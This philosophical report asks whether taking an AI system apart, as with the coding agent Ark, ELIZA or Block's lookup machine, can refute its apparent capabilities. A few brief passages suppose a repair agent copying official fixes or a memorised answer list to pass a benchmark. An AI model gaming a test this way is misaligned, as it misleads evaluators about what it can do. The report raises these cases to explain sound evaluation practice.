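# Can a system-level AI capability be refuted by decomposing it into components?

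## What a system-level capability is, and what taking it apart can show

Much of what AI now does comes from a language model working with other parts. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a likely continuation. The other parts include stored notes, routines that order the steps of a job, programs the model can call, and often a person who checks the outcome. A *system-level capability* is something the whole arrangement can do that no part can do alone. Because engineers assemble these systems from separate pieces, other people can take them apart, on paper or by removing a piece and seeing what stops working. People disagree about what this shows about the capability, and the dispute is partly philosophical because it concerns what it means for anything with parts to do something.

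### A program that repairs software

Software repair is a convenient case because the parts are few and easy to see. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small open-source program for teaching and research that edits other programs on request. Ark has 1,471 lines of Python, 18 of which form its central loop. It lacks a separate planning routine, but an engineer could add the one that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for a similar program in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. The result would be a repair agent with five parts: a model, tools, a memory, a planning routine and a person.

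Suppose an online shop's catalogue leaves out the last product on every page. Programmers call this an off-by-one error because a count stops one place too early. The user describes the fault in a file and starts the agent.

Ark's software first builds the model's input by joining 33 lines of standing instructions, the user's description, a list of the files already read and the searches already made, and the four latest steps with their results. It has to send all of this again at every step because the model retains nothing between calls. The model returns a short message containing a remark labelled "Thought", the name of one action, and whatever the action needs, such as a file name. On the first turn, the planning routine also prompts the model for a plan, perhaps "find the paging code, correct it, run the tests", and the software pastes the current version of that plan into every later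 input.

Suppose the model outputs a request to read the file that handles the catalogue. The model cannot open files, so the software opens it and adds the request and the file's contents to memory, a plain list of what the agent has done so far. This completes one cycle, and the next starts with a new input that includes the file's contents.

After a few cycles, the model outputs a patch, which lists lines to delete and their replacements. The software checks that the patch is well formed and shows it to the user. If the user approves, the software applies the patch to a copy of the project, and a tool runs the project's tests. In Valente's trial, Ark fixed a paging fault of this sort in 18 seconds and six tool calls without the planning routine.

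In this report, the *model* is the trained network alone, which turns an input into an output. The *harness* (sometimes called a scaffold) is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools, keeps its memory and controls when it stops. The *system* is the model together with its harness, tools, memory and any people who take part while it works. A *component* is any part of the system that someone can describe, remove or replace separately.

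Usage in the literature is less consistent, mostly about where the person belongs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists human feedback with test results and error messages among the things a harness uses to revise code. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the person a separate role, which is to set the task, clarify it and authorise actions that need approval. That role can also shrink to almost nothing. Users can let an agent run a given tool unattended, approve each use, or forbid it (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026).

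A *capability* is what something can reliably do over a stated range of tasks and conditions, so one success is not enough to establish it. Valente gave Ark ten maintenance tasks and it completed eight, but each task ran only once, and the same model can give different output on a second run. One of the two tasks it failed was to make the shop's program reject orders that had no customer or no products. Ark's patch passed every test that the agent could run, but when a hidden test supplied a customer record with no identification field, the program raised the wrong type of error. Anyone who had seen only the passing tests would have thought that Ark's partial repair was complete.

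### The argument from the parts

A *decomposition* is an account of how a capability arises from components and their interaction. The walk through Ark was an informal one. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, write out a general version for agents of this type. At step *t* the agent has an observation xₜ and a memory mₜ. It proceeds as follows:

- it retrieves the relevant context, cₜ = φ(xₜ, mₜ);
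- it reasons about that context, rₜ = R(xₜ, cₜ);
- it draws up a plan from its goal g and what it has so far, P(g, rₜ, cₜ);
- it picks an action uₜ from the plan, runs it through a tool and gets a result oₜ;
- it updates its memory, mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ bundles the observation, the action and the result.

None of these functions is a function for repairing software. The repair, if there is one, lies in running them round and round on an actual project. Here a sceptic has an opening, and the argument goes like this:

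1. The system does X.
2. Its doing X consists of A, B and C interacting.
3. None of A, B and C does X.
4. So nothing here really does X.

For the repair agent, X is repairing faults. The sceptic asks which component does this. The model only outputs text, the test tool runs one fixed command whatever the patch contains, the memory is a list, and the person reads a patch and says yes or no.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on how one divides the system. Qi and colleagues give reasoning and planning a function each, but in Ark a single call to the model produces both, along with the choice of action. It also depends on how broadly one defines X. If a user pasted the faulty file into the model's input, the model might well output the right correction unaided, but it could not find the file, apply the change or run the tests. So premise 3 seems to hold if X means the whole job, but it may be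 false if X means only "write the corrected line", in which case the ability is not a system-level one.

The conclusion, taken literally, also contradicts premise 1. Someone who offers the argument must therefore mean in premise 1 that the system *seems* to do X. They must also rely on a premise that usually goes unstated, that a whole does X only if at least one of its parts does X. Adding this premise makes the otherwise invalid argument valid.

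The unspoken premise is false as a general rule, and relying on it is called the *fallacy of composition*: assuming that what holds of each part must hold of the whole. No single singer can sing a chord, but a choir can. The *fallacy of division* is the reverse, assuming that what holds of the whole must hold of its parts. A newspaper may have appeared every day for a century without any of its reporters having worked that long. People who are impressed by AI commit the fallacy of division about as easily as sceptics commit the fallacy of composition. They watch the agent repair a fault and conclude that the model repairs faults.

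Neither label settles a case, though. Some properties carry over from the parts. If no ingredient of a cake contains nuts, the cake contains no nuts. Anyone who thinks repairing software is like the chord or the cake needs a reason specific to repairing software.

*Emergence* means that a whole has a property its parts lack, and philosophers distinguish a weak version from a strong one. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, gives the example of a building made of thousands of bricks, which provides shelter that no single brick can. In weak emergence, the new property comes from how the parts are arranged and interact, and someone who understood the arrangement well enough could explain the property completely. In strong emergence, the whole has new causal forces that are absent from the parts and act on them from above. Weak emergence is enough to account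 for the repair agent. Kim also classes the predictive ability of neural networks as weakly emergent, since a single artificial neuron cannot make the predictions that the trained network makes. Miehling and colleagues argue that a system of agents interacting with people, tools and each other can have a degree of agency that its components lack. However, their paper is a position paper, and the mechanisms in it are largely possibilities carried over from psychology and neuroscience. Whether a given system does more than its parts, and by how much, has to be measured.

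### Existence, ownership and kind

The word "really" in the conclusion leaves it unclear which of three claims the sceptic denies: that the system does X at all (the *existence* claim), that the model itself does X (the *ownership* claim), or that the process deserves a name such as "planning" or "reasoning" (the *kind* claim). A finding about the parts can refute one of these claims without being relevant to another.

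During Ark's development, Valente noticed that the model sometimes wrote the right correction but miscounted the lines in the patch's header. Git, the standard program that applies the patch, rejects patches with that error, so Ark's harness recounts the lines and rebuilds the header. Suppose the log of the catalogue repair shows that the harness had to correct the header. Then the model did not deliver the working patch by itself, which counts against the ownership claim. The existence claim is unaffected, because the catalogue now shows every product and the tests pass.

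This doesn't show that the capability belongs to the harness either. Ark first ran on two open-weight models from the Qwen family, and Valente found their performance generally unsatisfactory, particularly at following the message format and producing reliable patches. A commercial model, gpt-5.4-mini, did better. Valente gives no figures for this comparison, and the harness was still changing at the time, so this is only an engineer's impression. It is, however, what one would expect if both the model and the harness matter.

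Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed gives better evidence on ownership. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on 169 repair tasks with a small input window, using two configurations of the same harness. The control configuration kept the full history in the input and stopped the run when it no longer fitted. The other shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 with the control to 72 with the other configuration. Lewis built the harness and tuned its settings partly on tasks from the same benchmark families, and the gap nearly closed when the model had a very large input window, so the size of the effect depends on the window being small. Still, the claim "this model can solve these tasks" was incomplete without specifying the harness, and Lewis concludes that evaluations should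 test the model and harness as a unit.

The importance of the planning routine varies with the model. Fan and colleagues tested their agent with and without it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. With the smallest version of the Nemotron-3 model (30 billion parameters), removing the routine cut the success rate from 25.2% to 13.6%. Without it, 68.6% of runs ended before the agent had edited anything, compared with 27.8% with it. A good part of the small model's success therefore depended on a component outside the network. With the largest version (550 billion), removing the routine changed the success rate from 65.8% to 67.8%, a difference too small to count as a real change. The routine therefore brought no clear improvement in the large model's accuracy, although it did make the runs cheaper.

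We can't tell from these numbers whether the large model was planning. Fan and colleagues removed a stored plan, the instructions for keeping it and the tool for updating it. They point out that their result measures this scaffold, not planning as a general reasoning strategy. Whether what the agent did without the scaffold counts as planning depends on the kind of process it used, which a success rate doesn't measure.

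Disputes about kind continue. Ark's message format has a field labelled "Thought", and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to such labels in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, arguing that calling a model's intermediate text "thoughts" distorts how people build, evaluate and trust AI systems. They may be right, but the shop's catalogue would still be repaired. Kim discusses a similar pair of views about neural networks, that the trained network has an ability its neurons lack and that it is a mistake to infer human-like agency or personality from this.

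Other findings can undermine the existence claim. Ark's hidden test did so without anyone looking inside the agent, but sometimes the evidence comes from looking inside. Suppose the log showed that the agent had found the official correction and copied it. The fault would be gone, but "repairs faults" would badly misdescribe what the agent could do with a fault that nobody had corrected before. To prevent this, Fan and colleagues left web search out of their agent, because the tasks come from public GitHub issues and a search could have turned up the official fix.

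People who argue about such cases tend to take one of three positions. Some hold that a decomposition explains how the system does X and gives no reason to doubt that it does. Others hold that a decomposition can show X to be absent, because the parts turn out to be doing something that only looks like X from outside. A third group holds that X is real but belongs to the whole system and not to the model, a position reflected in the title of *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*.

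## The view that explaining a capability does not refute it

Scientists usually explain what a complicated thing does by describing the simpler things its parts do. A physiologist who works out how the heart, lungs and blood vessels carry oxygen round the body has not shown that the body fails to carry oxygen. Some people think that, in the same way, explaining how the repair agent's components produce a capability does not show that the agent lacks it.

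### Explaining a capacity by lesser ones

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave the standard description of this sort of explanation. One analyses a system's capacity into other capacities of the system or its components. The analysis succeeds if exercising these other capacities in an organised way "results in or amounts to" exercising the original one. By "organised" he means that one could write the arrangement as a program or flow chart.

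His plainest example is an assembly line. Each worker or machine completes one task, and the line can make the product because they can all do their tasks and the tasks happen in a certain order. He also mentions a person who knows nothing about cookery but bakes a cake by following a recipe in which no step takes special skill. Baking a cake amounts to doing these steps in the right order, with the oven on, so the person has baked one even though no single step, such as stirring or greasing a tin, is baking. Likewise, if repairing the catalogue amounts to finding the faulty line, changing it correctly and checking the change, no component has to perform a further act of repairing.

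Some decompositions explain very little. Cummins observes that each part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and that these combine into a general circulatory noise. This analysis is true but uninteresting, because the parts do much the same sort of thing as the whole. He thinks an analysis is more interesting the less sophisticated the parts' capacities are, the more they differ in type from the whole's capacity, and the more complex the organisation that makes up the difference. For Cummins, the appeal of computer models in psychology was that they might show how to get from storing ones and zeros to solving logic problems. By this standard, "it's only a text generator, a list and a fixed command" describes a promising explanation. Cummins adds that there is no sharp line between analyses that explain and analyses that don't.

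Daniel Dennett reached a similar view from a different problem. Supposing that a little man, or *homunculus*, inside the head does the seeing or planning doesn't explain how a person sees or plans, because someone then has to explain how the homunculus does it. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes his solution from thirty years earlier. An AI programmer starts with a task such as understanding questions in English and divides it among subsystems that evaluate, remember and so on. These are homunculi too, but the programmer divides each of them into smaller and "less clever" ones. Eventually each only has to pick the larger of two numbers when told to, which a machine can do. The regress ends because each level leaves less cleverness to explain.

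In 2008 Dennett still thought this "basically right", though he regretted having compared the mind to a committee. The comparison suggested an orderly bureaucracy, and he had come to believe that neurons compete with one another for energy and influence. He changed his view of how the parts are organised, but remained just as sure that a single neuron isn't conscious in any rich sense, on the grounds that athlete's foot would then be conscious too.

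Both accounts imply that a complete explanation of a capacity ends in parts that lack it, since any part that still had it would itself need explaining. Intermediate stages may include parts that have the capacity. For example, an account of how a firm plans its year can mention a manager who plans and still be informative. In *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, Sober (1982) questions the stronger requirement that components always be more rudimentary than the capacity they explain. Other philosophers had drawn this requirement from Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works by its "dormitive virtue". The case against the sceptic needs only the weaker claim that a complete explanation ends in parts without the capacity.

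### Would the same reasoning refute human planning?

The sceptic's argument relied on the premise that a whole does X only if at least one of its parts does X. Put this together with the claim that complete explanations end in parts without X, and it follows that nothing has a capacity that anyone could completely explain. This is the basis of the *overgeneralisation argument*, which applies the sceptic's reasoning to people:

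1. If the absence of planning from every part showed that a system does not plan, this would hold for brains as well as for software.
2. No neuron plans.
3. People plan.
4. So the absence of planning from every part does not show that a system does not plan.

*Computers checkmate human brain*, a Minnesota Daily article about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, asks rhetorically whether people would "suddenly cease to be intelligent" if neurophysiologists worked out how the brain produces thought.

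This objection to the general premise seems to me decisive for anyone who thinks that brains do our planning. But a careful sceptic need not hold that premise. She can say that only some decompositions refute a capability, namely those in which the parts do something other than what its name implies. She might mention ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that built many of its replies from the user's own words, or the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that finds every reply in a vast stored list. Nobody expects neuroscientists to discover that people plan by looking up answers in a stored list, so the comparison with brains does not help to show that a machine that works that way can plan.

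This reply saves the sceptic's position but gives her more to do. She has to name the feature that refutes, and then show that the system has it and that a human planner does not. "It's only a model called in a loop" fails this test, because it complains that the parts are simple, and the parts of a brain are simple too. "It found the official correction and copied it" does better, since it names something the system did in place of repairing. A sceptic might also say that a real planner wouldn't need to have its plan pasted back into its input at every step. That would rule out a good many human project managers, who would be lost without their written plans. (Some philosophers, under the name of *extended cognition*, even count such notes as part of the person's mind.)

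The overgeneralisation argument addresses the questions of existence and kind, because it blocks the inference from "no part plans" to "nothing here plans" or "this isn't planning". It doesn't settle the question of ownership in the model's favour. If the neurons don't plan and the person does, the corresponding claim about software is that the system plans, whatever one says about the network inside it. The argument also doesn't show that any AI system can plan, only that one objection to saying so fails.

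### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Leibniz accepted the consequence that the overgeneralisation argument treats as absurd, that brains do not perceive. In a passage of his *Monadology* (1714), reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged to the size of a mill so that a visitor could walk inside. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another", and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to any machine or compound. He would have said the same of a brain enlarged to that size, so a sceptic who thinks that brains can think and software cannot needs a different argument.

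Leibniz's mill is persuasive partly because he chose perception as his example. One could know every movement in the machine and still wonder why any of it comes with experience. Repairing software is different, because we count it as done when the program works as it should. If the visitor walked through an enlarged repair agent and followed the whole sequence, she would understand why the catalogue ended up complete, and nothing about the repair would be left to explain. She would miss the repair only if she looked for it in a single component. So the mill doesn't undermine the existence claim for this sort of capability, though it could bear on the kind claim if someone uses "planning" or "reasoning" to mean a conscious process.

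The visitor's impression may also be poor evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1984 thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole supposes that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of its work. The neurons would find it implausible that squirting chemicals could produce someone who understands English. They would be wrong, even though each could closely observe its own part of the process.

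### The Chinese Room

People can also do the machinery's work themselves. In Anatoly Mickevich's 1961 story "The Game", 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium, do small calculations on binary numbers and pass the results to their neighbours. After four hours they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though they only learn this the next day. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. He may be right, but the students together still produced a Russian sentence with the same meaning as the Portuguese one.

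In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replies to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer whether he ate it, though the story doesn't say. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching the symbols by their shapes. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols he receives are stories and others are questions, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands no Chinese either.

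If the capability is answering questions about Chinese stories, Searle accepts that it exists, since he stipulates in his thought experiment that the answers are good. He denies that the process producing them is understanding. He argues this from the man's lack of understanding, which invites the objection that the understanding might belong to the whole system rather than to the man.

Searle calls this objection the *systems reply*. Its proponents concede that the man doesn't understand, but argue that he is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system does understand.

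Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the steps in his head and leave the room. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Since the system is just a part of him, Searle says, it can't understand Chinese either. This version is meant to settle who would have the understanding by leaving the man as the only candidate.

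A defender might say that the man now has two subsystems in him, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that a stomach can be described as processing information, with an input, an output and a program in between, yet nobody wants to say that stomachs understand. Both remarks concern what understanding requires beyond the right answers.

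The best criticism of Searle's argument that I know of attacks his reasoning but leaves his conclusion open. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland points out that the original argument draws a conclusion about the system from a premise about the man. This is the fallacy of composition again, since a firm can export pyjamas even if its cleaner has never sold any abroad. The version in which the man memorises the program avoids this mistake, but it needs a new premise that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it either. To show that this premise is false, Copeland imagines researchers imprinting a theorem-proving program on a small patch of a man's cortex and wiring the patch to a keyboard and a screen. Part of the man can then prove theorems that he can't.

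The example refutes the premise as a general rule even if, as Searle could insist, the patch doesn't understand its theorems, because the patch only has to prove them. The rule might still hold for understanding in particular, but Copeland doubts that anyone could defend that exception, and notes that Searle never says why the rule should be true at all.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a related point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Using names from Stevenson's novel, he calls the man who has memorised the rules Mr. Hyde and the process that the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy says that Jekyll does, provided that "certain other conditions for understanding are met". This separates whatever understands Chinese from the body it occupies, but the proviso doesn't settle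 whether a process of this kind can understand, because Searle holds that running a program can never be enough to meet such conditions.

The rejoinders don't establish that the room understands. Copeland agrees with Searle that merely asserting the systems reply begs the question, and he thinks Schank's program understood nothing.

Searle defends only a narrow version of the argument from the parts, which applies to decomposition into operations on symbols that the system identifies only by shape. He accepts that machines can think, since we are such machines, and allows that a manufactured one might think too if it had the right causal powers. He also holds that learning how a system works inside can overturn a judgement based on its behaviour. If a robot behaved just like a person, he says, we would credit it with a mind only until we learned that a formal program was producing the behaviour.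 The overgeneralisation argument doesn't apply to this version, because Searle has named a feature that he thinks brains don't rely on. His account is weaker on human understanding, which he attributes to the biology of the brain without saying which features of that biology produce it. That makes it hard to check whether a given machine lacks them.

### Deep Blue and the AI effect

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Many commentators said the machine had no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of possible sequences of moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought this a bad argument because it assumes that intelligent behaviour can come only from intelligent steps. He argued that any substantive explanation of intelligence will refer to smaller bits of behaviour that are not intelligent,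 and that these will look just as blind as Deep Blue's search.

McDermott also asks how people know that grandmasters don't examine 200 million sequences a second. The usual answer is that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of nearly everything that goes on in their minds. McDermott thinks that grandmasters probably work differently from Deep Blue. If their skill came mostly from comparing the current position with 10,000 they had studied, he says, the right one would just occur to them, and we would call it insight. If a computer did the same, we could watch it work through all 10,000. He concludes that if the two methods give essentially the same intelligent results, both are intelligent.

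This last step assumes that results settle the matter, which Searle denies. McDermott makes the same assumption when he argues that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. (In Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, an exchange on an academic discussion list, a contributor made the same point using the Wright brothers.) An aeroplane flies if it travels through the air under control, however it does so. McDermott assumes that thinking is like flying in this respect, and so assumes an answer to the question about kind.

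McDermott nevertheless agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or at most a "little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could win a game but couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards. Anyone could establish this by giving the machine another task, without looking inside it.

The reaction to Deep Blue is a standard example of the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that when researchers solve a problem, people no longer regard the solution as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand a system, they often see it as "just computation".

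The AI effect, critics' habit of discounting a capability once a machine has it, doesn't show that the critics are wrong in a particular case, though defenders of AI systems sometimes cite it as if it did. Critics may also have a sound reason for changing their minds about a test. People took good chess as a sign of intelligence because humans who play it well can do many other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, and people who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that a machine can play it well without those other abilities.

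The charge is fairer against a critic who adds a new requirement only after a machine has met the old one, or who wouldn't apply the requirement to people. Even then, it gives us reason to distrust the critic, but we still have to find out whether the requirement is sensible and whether the machine meets it.

### Agency from simpler agents

Miehling and colleagues, who apply this way of thinking to current AI agents, use a notion of *functional agency* with three conditions. The system must be able to generate actions towards an objective, using information from its environment. It must represent how actions relate to outcomes. When that relation changes, it must adapt to maintain or improve its performance. Suppose someone has moved the shop's paging code to another folder, so a search that used to find it comes back empty. A repair agent meets the third condition if it starts looking elsewhere,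 but not if it repeats the same search.

Functional agency comes in degrees. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because its response to temperature is fixed. Miehling and colleagues rank language models low because, in their view, these models have only correlations between prompts and responses. They rank humans highest because humans can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. Their main claim is that a system can rank high even if some of its components don't. In their simplest example, one agent splits up a task and sets a subgoal for a second agent. Each agent alone only chooses the means to a goal it was given, but the pair has set one of its own goals.

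The claim is that a certain degree of agency exists and belongs to the system. Miehling and colleagues define agency by what a system does, which lets them avoid the question of whether agency involves any experience. Their starting point is less simple than Dennett's adders and subtractors, because a language model already has a little functional agency on their scale, so they are describing how more agency comes from less.

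The paper contains no experiment that shows this by comparing a system with its agents working separately. For causal reasoning, Miehling and colleagues draw on the neuroscientific idea that brains build models of cause and effect by reducing their prediction errors. They suggest that an AI agent could "hypothetically" do something similar, but note that current agentic systems are not known to use the explicit version of this method. They also say that such capabilities won't appear automatically and that designers would have to provide for them.

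The human user is a further difficulty, because people rank highest on the scale. If a system adapts well to new circumstances, the person may be doing the adapting. Showing that the agency comes from the interaction of simpler agents would require keeping the person's help constant and finding changes that the agents can cope with together but not separately.

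## The view that the parts can show a capability to be absent

A sceptic can accept that planning may come from parts that don't plan and still hold that some explanations of how a system works are evidence against a capability it appears to have. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, meant his account of ELIZA, his program that held typed conversations, usually in the manner of a psychotherapist, to work this way. Weizenbaum (1966) writes that once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum thought few programs needed such an explanation more than ELIZA.

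### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords, dropping a keyword when it finds one of higher rank. Each keyword has templates for splitting up a sentence, and each template has rules for building a reply from the pieces. One template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". One of the template's rules keeps only the third piece and puts "What makes you think I" before it and "you" after it, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would treat any other words in the third position the same way, because the program doesn't use their meaning.

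If ELIZA finds no keyword in the input, it prints a stock remark or goes back to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has anything to do with the user's boyfriend making them come there. A therapist who asked that would have noticed a connection between the bullies and the boyfriend, but ELIZA asked because it had found no keyword in "Bullies" and had stored an earlier sentence about the boyfriend.

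Weizenbaum says that the knowledge and insight people found in ELIZA were their own contribution to the conversation. He chose psychotherapy because patients accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking.

IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum had told them how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But whether people stop being impressed by a program doesn't show whether it has a capability. "I could have written that" is no reason to deny a capability either, since a competent programmer could also have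 written Ark's 18-line loop.

The explanation damages ELIZA's reputation because it lets us predict failures. Every reply is a rearranged phrase, a stock remark or something saved from earlier in the conversation, so the program could not answer a simple question about the boat ride. Anyone who understood what they had been told could answer such a question. The explanation therefore refutes the claim that ELIZA understands what people tell it, but not the claim that it can keep a conversation going.

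### What the sceptic has to add

"It has parts" never refutes a claim by itself. Sceptics who succeed add at least one of these premises:

- The process is of the wrong kind, so that nothing working this way does X, however good its results are.
- The process works only over a narrow range, and the claim covers more than that.
- One part does all the work, and the claim gives the credit to another part.

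Each premise needs its own evidence. Showing that a process is of the wrong kind requires an argument about what X means. Showing that its range is narrow requires testing it outside that range, and showing that one part produces the behavior by itself requires replacing or removing the others. The premise about range is enough to show that ELIZA lacks X, and anyone who could use the program could have confirmed that premise. Knowing the mechanism still helps, because it suggests which inputs to try.

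### Block's lookup machine

When a system fails some of its tests, it is hard to tell whether we think less of it because of its internal workings or because of its failures. The philosopher Ned Block therefore imagined a machine that never fails. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. That idea refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

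The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposes that a large and clever team writes out all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. They record these on tape. When a judge types a sentence A, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It always has a sensible reply, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a member of the team thought of it.

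Block rejects the objection that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers in this sense. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he argues, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents had a lot to do with it. He adds in a footnote that the lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without anyone writing its replies. So his argument depends on the premise that searching a list is the wrong kind of process, not on the team having done the work.

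Block rules out only one very simple kind of processing, whereas Searle uses the Chinese Room to rule out all symbol manipulation. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that the simple processing lacks. That makes his argument hard to apply to anything between a lookup table and a person, which includes every AI system that people now argue about.

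Nobody could build the machine. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and he allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if it is physically impossible to build. He also thinks a reduced version might be feasible. The team could limit the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and arrange the replies as a branching tree so that shared openings are recorded only once. The machine would only have to do as well as real people, who get bored and stop listening, so a modest tree and some of ELIZA's tricks might be enough. Block concedes that these measures only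 delay the point at which the table becomes too large.

Dennett proposed excluding the machine by redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly using a method that avoids this explosion in size. Block replied that this conceded his point, because the new definition includes a condition on what happens inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different reply, attributing the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, Block hasn't shown that we need to look inside the machine.

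I think Block's example shows that good results can't *guarantee* intelligence. But it gives little reason to suspect any actual system that copes with a wide range of new problems, because the table would need impossibly many entries, which also makes it a bad explanation of such a system. A fixed benchmark may need only a small table. An agent could get full marks on SWE-bench Verified from a list of the official fixes, which would fit easily on a memory stick.

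### Chollet on buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can get much the same effect without storing any answers to the test itself. He wrote that they can "buy" skill at almost any task, either with their own knowledge or with training data, and that this skill may be weak evidence of what the system could do elsewhere.

A chatbot whose engineer has written an answer for every expected question gets its skill from the engineer's knowledge. Chollet says that the only intelligence at work is the engineer's, and that the program has no more of it than the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. To show how data can also produce skill, he uses a *hashtable*, a data structure that stores answers under labels. In his version, a new situation gets the answer stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited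 training data, this would be enough to master any video game, because the table would hold so many situations, each with a good move, that every new situation would be close to one of them. The system generalises a little, since it can handle situations it hasn't met, but adding data doesn't make it generalise any further.

Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

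Chollet gives the same answer to people who accuse sceptics of the AI effect. He argues that skill at chess is a sign of general ability only in a player who had to use that ability to learn the game. He therefore proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its designers built in, how much experience it has had and how different the new tasks are from that experience.

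Chollet relies on the premise about range. OpenAI Five won its matches, so the existence claim holds if X is "beat these players at this version of the game". The claim fails only if X is something broader, such as adapting to opponents in general. Suppose the repair agent's designers had written a rule for off-by-one paging faults into the harness. The agent would still have repaired the shop's catalogue, but we would have no reason to expect it to repair anything else.

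One can accept this and still reject Chollet's account of deep learning models and his definition of intelligence. He wrote in 2019 that the evidence pointed to these models being much like his hashtable, though he allowed that later ones might generalise better. A recent experiment suggests that training can do more than store entries in a table. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained models on chess, web text and a written notation for molecules, leaving out the examples that would teach one particular skill, such as judging the safety of the king in chess, and putting them back later. Models that had made enough general progress then acquired the skill with only 30%, 24% and 38%, respectively, of the training data that a model starting from nothing needed. Chollet's hashtable would show no such reduction. As for his definition,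 *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that this is all the ordinary notion includes.

### Workarounds for missing abilities

If one ability can stand in for another, a good result on a task doesn't show which of them produced it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by testing abilities separately. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning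 from recent experience.

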